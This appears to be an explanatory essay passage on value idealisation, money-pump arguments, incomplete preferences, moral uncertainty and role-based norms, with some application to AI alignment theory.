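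Several readers replied that the story depends on bad reasoning. Armstrong 5's decision to value everything worthwhile is circular, and a smarter version of Armstrong should be better at noticing this. Also, a vague boundary doesn't make everything on both sides of it equal. But these mistakes are easier to find after seeing where they lead. One reader imagined an AI system asking for a general rule to identify the first forbidden step. The human isn't smart enough to give one and asks for more intelligence. The system then asks which ways of increasing intelligence are safe.

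One precaution is to let Armstrong 1 veto any change whose eventual results he finds objectionable, but a committed racist with the same veto would never stop being racist. As a compromise, another reader suggested limiting extrapolation to two or three steps. Armstrong would then stop at caring about all sentient creatures, which many people would consider an improvement. But the number of steps is arbitrary, and a single step can be disastrous if it is large enough.

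The readers also discussed letting the first and last versions argue, and accepting the final values only if the last version convinced the first. The argument would have to exclude hypnosis, brainwashing and clever manipulation. People can recognise the crudest forms of these, but Armstrong 7 might consider something honest persuasion that Armstrong 1 would call manipulation.

### Choosing among idealisations

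On one view, something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of them would value it. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there may be no neutral way to choose the right kind of reflection. If a person's true values were already written down somewhere in the brain, we could check whether a process of reflection preserved them. But on this view, the process is supposed to determine what the values are. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the process.

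One way to work out what a person would prefer after reflection is to imagine giving them full information, whether or not they would want it. This works for factual mistakes, such as that of a man who wants to make a robot happy because he thinks it is a conscious puppy. It doesn't work nearly as well for inconsistency. Carlsmith gives the example of Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Carlsmith supposes that she would drop the last preference on reflection. But if she already knows everything about the three cities, no further fact can give her a reason to drop that preference rather than another.

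A fully informed person might also be unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that perform an incomprehensible computation. Galaxy Joe says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has just become an alien.

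Another way is to use the kind of reflection the person actually favours. But people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about anything else. This approach also gives their preferences about reflection authority over all their other preferences, and assumes they can't be wrong about how to reflect. Someone might, for example, favour a method that fixed their beliefs early and never exposed them to the truth.

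The last way is to use the kind of reflection that the person would favour after reflecting, which is circular. Many processes would lead people to approve of them afterwards, so this approval doesn't show that a process was good. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it will probably come to think that reading it was enlightening, but would have called it brainwashing beforehand.

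One reply is that the choice may not matter, because most reasonable kinds of reflection might lead to similar values. Even if they don't, the resulting values may overlap a good deal. Carlsmith thinks that almost none of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can count those desires as mistakes without deciding which self is the right one. The idea of what someone would want after reflection may be useful even if it is vague, just as there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs they must have.

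Always following reflection is reasonable for someone who has no firm view about population ethics, because they gain if the different processes converge and lose nothing if they don't. But it is a bad choice for someone with strong convictions, who could lose them to a process that they had no particular reason to trust.

A more modest reply is to take small steps. People can often identify conditions under which they would think better, such as being rested, safe and well informed, and can let the version of themselves in those conditions choose the next improvement. This is a sensible way to begin, but once they have fixed the obvious problems, they still have to decide how much weight to give simplicity, sympathy or a strong intuition, and those are partly value judgments.

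Carlsmith argues that people have to make some of these choices themselves, and that they should treat their idealised selves as advisers rather than authorities. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self's values even if every process of reflection led to them.

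## Deciding how much consistency to require

Some conflicts will survive any amount of reflection. Carlsmith's Francene, for example, may keep her cycle of preferences among New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles however much she learns about the cities. An analyst can insist that she give up one of these preferences, or can use a decision procedure that doesn't need a complete ranking. The best-known argument for insisting is that people with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started.

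### The money pump

Suppose Francene has a plane ticket to New York, and each of her preferences is strong enough that she would pay $1 to act on it. A trader offers her three swaps:

| Swap | Why she accepts | Her ticket afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She prefers Los Angeles to New York | Los Angeles | $1 |
| 2 | She prefers San Francisco to Los Angeles | San Francisco | $2 |
| 3 | She prefers New York to San Francisco | New York | $3 |

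She now has her original ticket and $3 less, and the trader can start again. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a 1955 version about a new professor who cares more about pay when the difference in pay is large and more about rank when it is small. He pays a dean $60 for three changes of contract and ends up with the contract he started with.

The argument assumes that Francene minds losing the money. Gustafsson accepts that someone who doesn't prefer having more money can lose it without being irrational, so the trader has to take payment in something Francene cares about. The argument also assumes that somebody makes the offers in the right order while her preferences stay the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument that competitive markets drive out such traders, which would protect people with inconsistent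 preferences.

The three swaps also work only if Francene treats each choice as her last, as the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out. If she knows about all three offers, she can reason backwards. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead to New York with $3 less. She prefers Los Angeles to that, so she stops after the first swap, having paid $1 for a city she likes better.

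Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version. He replaces it with one that works on a person who knows the whole plan. The trader makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as Francene accepts one:

1. Keep the New York ticket and pay $1.
2. Swap New York for San Francisco, free of charge.
3. Swap New York for Los Angeles, free of charge.

At the third offer she would take Los Angeles. So at the second she is choosing between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and she would take San Francisco. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to San Francisco, and she would rather have New York with $1 less. She pays $1 for a ticket she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. If her preferences between the cities don't depend on how rich she is, a longer series of offers can cost her over a million dollars.

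The obvious reply is that Francene should plan to refuse everything and stick to the plan. Gustafsson considers six versions of this reply in *Money-Pump Arguments* and rejects them all. If Francene sticks to the plan while preferring Los Angeles, she acts against a preference that already reflects everything she cares about. If making the plan stops her preferring Los Angeles, she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument recommends. She might say that she cares about not being exploited, but Gustafsson thinks that once she can no longer get New York for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost and shouldn't matter to her. This seems too quick, because many people keep to plans they are tempted to abandon, and few of them would accept that they are irrational.

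The classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. It doesn't cover a coffee drinker who finds one lump of sugar as good as two, and two as good as three, but prefers three to one. Gustafsson fixes this by adding small costs. If the cup with two lumps costs a penny and the cup with three costs two pence, the drinker should prefer one lump to two, two to three, and still three to one, which is a cycle like Francene's.

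### Whether the loss is a reason to change

Even if Francene can't avoid the loss, it isn't obvious that she has a reason of her own to become consistent. She prefers New York to New York with $3 less, so she has lost by her own standards. But she also thought each of the three swaps was worth more than the $1 she paid, so by the same standards she gained each time. It isn't clear why she should trust the direct comparison and ignore those gains.

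A conflict between two preferences can also spread to others. Suppose someone finds an apple exactly as good as $1 in one comparison and exactly as good as $2 in another. If indifference is transitive, then $1 is as good to them as $2, and further trades can make almost anything as good as anything else. A person who accepted all of this would have no more reason to become more consistent than to become less consistent.

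People hold some preferences much more firmly than others. Francene would probably give up a mild preference for San Francisco over Los Angeles before she gave up the view that paying $3 for nothing is bad. That gives her a reason to break the cycle, but the reason comes from the strength of her particular preferences rather than from the axioms. It also doesn't determine which of the three preferences she should drop.

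Cyclic preferences can cause problems even when no trader exploits them. Someone who prefers Los Angeles to New York, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and New York to San Francisco could keep changing their destination until the flights are full. Treating the three cities as equally good would at least allow them to stop.

A cycle can also cost an organisation money. Suppose a health department reviews its screening programme every year and switches whenever its rule ranks another programme higher. If the rule contains a cycle among three programmes, the department will pay for three reorganisations and end up with its original programme. Cycles are therefore a more serious fault in a rule for repeated decisions than in one person's views about a single trip.

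### Incomplete preferences and the missing theorem

The case against incomplete preferences is weaker. In the forum post *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. The person still can't rank them when a dollar is added to the egg, so they aren't indifferent between the two.

Suppose this person has the egg. They could swap it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg to the album, and then swap the album for the egg with $1 less. They would have paid $1 for nothing, but their preferences don't require them to make either swap. They can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. After turning down the egg, they would refuse the egg with $1 less and keep the album.

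Thornley argues that this policy defeats every money pump for completeness without requiring anyone to act against a preference, provided that they know what offers are coming and their strict preferences are transitive. Suppose someone has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would make them act against a preference if it excluded B for being worse than A and they preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so someone with foresight would have taken A at the start.

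Gustafsson has a scheme that is supposed to make the loss unavoidable. The trader again leaves as soon as the person accepts an offer:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The person might accept the fourth offer, because they can't rank the egg against the album with $1 less. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave them worse off than accepting it and couldn't get them anything they prefer, so they would accept it. At the second offer, they then choose between the egg with $2 less and the album, and could take either. So refusing the first offer might cost them $2 and can't lead to anything they prefer to the egg with $1 less. Gustafsson concludes that they must pay the $1.

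Under Thornley's policy, someone who had refused to pay $1 for the egg would never pay $2 for it, so refusing the first offer would be safe. Gustafsson excludes such policies by assuming that only the options still available should affect a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the policy's success is a reason to doubt that assumption, and they note that many decision theorists don't consider completeness a requirement of rationality. This matters because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, although his argument against Francene's cycle doesn't.

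Writers on AI safety often claimed that theorems prove that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley, whose title refers to this claim, argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments, about bets that guarantee a loss, restrict a person's probabilities but not their preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the outset. Money pumps come closest, but they rest on disputable premises such as the one about sunk costs.

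One commenter replied that the theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence, and that completeness seems reasonable. The commenter also challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem dumb. That is a fair challenge to a prediction about AI systems, but it doesn't provide the missing theorem.

The forum post *Why Not Subagents?* defends the opposite view. It begins with an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and so never trades. The post concedes that there is nothing inherently wrong with this, but argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will end up with complete preferences. A reader replied in the post's discussion that the argument considers only a short-sighted rule, under which the agent refuses any trade that looks worse on even one of its utility functions.

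Sami Petersen developed a more far-sighted rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. A critic in the discussion of that post objected that the agent merely completes its preferences at the first step, by picking a plan and then acting as if it had preferred that plan all along. This objection matters to anyone who wants an agent's preferences to stay incomplete, but much less to an analyst, because a person who can't rank two policies can leave the question open until they have to choose, as long as they remember what they turned down.

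### Ranking only where choices agree

To handle conflicting choices, Bernheim and Rangel rank X above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. This has to hold across every menu and frame the analyst judges relevant.

If the record includes a choice from every menu, the resulting ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose X ranked above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. The person then couldn't choose any of the three from a menu of only those three, but they have to choose something.

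A record of pairwise choices alone does not rule out cycles. Francene always picks the same city from each pair, so no two of her choices conflict directly and the method reproduces her cycle. To remove the cycle, the analyst has to ask her to choose among all three cities. If she picks New York, the method stops ranking Los Angeles above New York and leaves the two unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available. It still ranks New York above San Francisco and San Francisco above Los Angeles. The method then avoids cycles but does not guarantee transitivity.

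The method keeps every comparison that doesn't depend on the frame, and it doesn't require a theory of the person's errors. But a single slip can remove a ranking. Someone who gives their usual answer 99% of the time has about an 18% chance of departing from it at least once in 20 answers, and a 63% chance in 100, so asking more often tends to leave fewer rankings. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard choices when there is separate evidence of a mistake, but there is often no such evidence. The method could be changed to ignore rare departures, as Ok and Tserenjigmid's does.

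In a forced choice, the analyst can rule out any option that ranks below another on the menu. This rule never eliminates an option the person would choose from that menu in some relevant frame. That is reassuring, but when customers take whatever is at the front, it leaves a cafeteria manager, who must put something there, with no advice on what to choose.

### Sets of utility functions

An analyst can also keep every utility function that fits the record about equally well, and rank one option above another only if all of the functions do. Both the linear and the capped rule for valuing lives saved rank saving 100 people above saving 50. But they rank saving 10,000 people for certain and a 1% chance of saving a billion in opposite orders, so the analyst leaves those two options unranked.

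The set is still informative about similar gambles. Both rules favour the certain option if the chance of saving a billion people is below 0.001%, and the gamble if it is above about 63%. The analyst can report that the record determines the choice outside this range but not within it.

This kind of procedure follows naturally from giving up completeness. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions can represent them. The person finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set.

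*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) shows how to learn such a set from choices. A person picks every option they wouldn't reject, rather than a single favourite, and the model estimates how many utility functions would explain the answers. In the paper's example, someone may be unable to choose between laptops because they care about both speed and weight, or because they don't know whether they will use the laptop for simulations or office work. An analyst should try to find out which reason applies, because more information could settle the second case but may not help with the first.

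A set of utility functions can even rank options whose possible outcomes are incomparable. In an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds $1 to the box on the right. Whichever way the coin landed, the person doesn't prefer the contents of the right-hand box to those of the left. But each box has the same chance of containing the egg, so the extra dollar gives the right-hand box a higher expected utility on every function. Hare thinks the person should take the right-hand box. In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) refines Hare's rule by considering every consistent way of completing the preferences, and argues that the refined rule resists a weak form of money pump.

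When the set gives no verdict, the analyst can look for a compromise. Suppose there is a third programme, which would save 9,000 people for certain and have a 0.5% chance of saving a billion more:

| Programme | Linear rule | Capped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certain: save 10,000 people | 10,000 | 6,321 |
| Gamble: 1% chance of saving a billion | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Mixed: save 9,000, with a 0.5% chance of a billion more | 5,009,000 | 5,955 |

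No programme beats another on both rules, so unanimity keeps all three. It gives no reason to choose the mixed programme, even though that programme achieves about half of the best possible score on the linear rule and 94% on the capped rule. A stricter version of unanimity, which keeps only options that are best on at least one rule, would eliminate the mixed programme.

### Moral uncertainty

Someone who can say how likely each rule is to be right can get a definite answer. The simplest method is to follow the most probable rule. This always gives an answer in a forced choice unless there is a tie, but it ignores how much is at stake according to the other rules. A person who gives one rule a probability of 51% would act as though they were certain of it.

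For theories whose values are comparable, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord instead recommend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) multiplying each theory's value for an option by the theory's probability, then choosing the option with the highest total. With equal probabilities for the linear and capped rules, the gamble scores about 5 million, the mixed programme about 2.5 million and the certain option about 8,000. The gamble still scores highest if the linear rule has a probability of only 0.2%, because that rule assigns much larger values than the capped rule.

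This result depends on how the analyst matches the two scales. Both rules value one life at about 1 when few lives are at stake, which seems a natural unit. The analyst could instead make them agree on the value of a billion lives, by dividing every number on the linear rule by 100,000. With equal probabilities, the certain option would then score about 3,160, the mixed programme 3,000 and the gamble 100. This reverses the verdict without changing the probabilities or either rule's own recommendations. Choosing a unit is harder still for theories such as the total and average views of population, which measure different quantities.

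Another method gives the theories equal influence by putting them on scales of the same size. If the best programme under each rule scores 1 and the worst scores 0, and both rules are equally likely, the certain option and the gamble each score 0.5 and the mixed programme scores 0.72. The mixed programme wins whenever the linear rule's probability is between about 11% and 65%. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise the variance of the scores when theories aren't comparable, which leads to the same choice here if the rules are equally likely. But equalising the scales discards the linear rule's implication that the stakes are enormous. Adding or removing a programme can also change the scales and therefore the winner.

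The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates for the linear rule might concede many small decisions in exchange for winning a few very large ones. This could preserve more information about what matters most under each theory, but the outcome depends on the bargaining rules, and there is no agreement on what those should be.

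### Cluster thinking

All of these methods require numbers. In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a less formal approach he called cluster thinking. A person looks at a decision from several perspectives, notes what each one favours, and weighs each by its reliability. He contrasted cluster thinking with sequence thinking, in which a person makes a best guess at every step of a single argument and accepts whatever follows.

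The difference is clearest when one perspective involves an enormous number. In sequence thinking, a 1% chance of saving a billion people is worth 10 million lives, which outweighs almost anything else. A cluster thinker limits the influence of any one uncertain perspective. They might count the calculation in favour of the gamble, but also consider that the 1% is a guess, that ambitious projects have often disappointed, and that most people would think it wrong to give up 10,000 lives for such poor odds. Those three considerations could outweigh the calculation however many lives it involved.

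This approach keeps considerations that nobody has managed to express in a formula, and it always allows a decision. Dawes's finding that roughly weighted formulas often beat expert judges offers it some indirect support, although his formulas predicted outcomes that researchers could check. Its weakness is that it has no rule for choosing the weights. Two people who agree about every perspective can reach different decisions, and a person who dislikes a conclusion can always find another perspective to outweigh it. People may also count the same consideration twice under different names. Karnofsky preferred sequence thinking for exploring and discussing ideas, where it helps to make every step explicit, and cluster thinking for final decisions.

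### Different norms for different roles

People can also avoid a conflict by using different standards in different roles. A doctor who allocates kidneys shouldn't favour her own son, but as his mother she may spend far more on his health than on a stranger's. A single ranking of her son's health against a stranger's would be wrong in at least one of these roles.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. People are usually willing to trade their values off against each other within a limited task, so a utility function may work well for that task even if no such function could represent all of their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against completing people's preferences for them, because a system that did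 this might steer someone towards a particular career before they had formed any preference about it.

Requiring consistency only within each role keeps the context of each preference, which a single ranking loses. A person forced to choose follows the norms of the role they are in. This approach fails when two roles apply at once, as when a doctor's son joins the waiting list the doctor manages. The usual solution is for another doctor to decide. Choices about the size of future populations have no equivalent solution, because no established role comes with norms for making them.

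### When to use one ranking

Some axioms deserve stricter enforcement than others. An analyst has good reason to remove strict cycles from any rule that people will use repeatedly, because such cycles can cause avoidable losses and because participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study usually revised choices that violated transitivity. The case for independence is weaker, since participants revised violations of it much less often and Gustafsson's argument for it depends on completeness. Completeness is the least important axiom to enforce in advance.

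A single ranking is most useful for frequent, familiar decisions. A transplant service needs one because it makes similar choices every week, patients should be able to find out how it makes them, and its staff can't debate every kidney. Some pairs of patients will be so close that their order is nearly arbitrary, but a fixed order still prevents the service from treating similar patients differently depending on who is on duty. If different rules that fit the record give the same answer, the service can use the simplest.

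The analyst should keep several rankings when they fit the record about equally well but disagree about the decision at hand. One example is the choice between 10,000 lives for certain and a chance of a billion. Averaging the two rules would hide how the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of unit. It is better to show the person what each rule recommends, remove the options that every rule rejects, and look for an option, like the mixed programme, that does reasonably well under all of them.

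If the disagreement remains, the analyst should ask the person the easiest question that would help settle it. For the two rules about lives, that might be the earlier question about a coin toss and 5,000 certain lives. The analyst should ask it more than once and in different ways. If the answers change, the analyst should leave the options unranked, because asking until a convenient answer appears would only invent a preference for the person.

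The analyst and the person should agree in advance on what to do when there is no time to ask or the person can't answer, such as taking the option that is easiest to reverse. The analyst should record the decision and the options it ruled out, so that a later choice doesn't leave the person with something worse than they have already refused. The record should also mark the decision as a tie-break. Otherwise the next analyst may mistake it for a preference and fit a rule to it.
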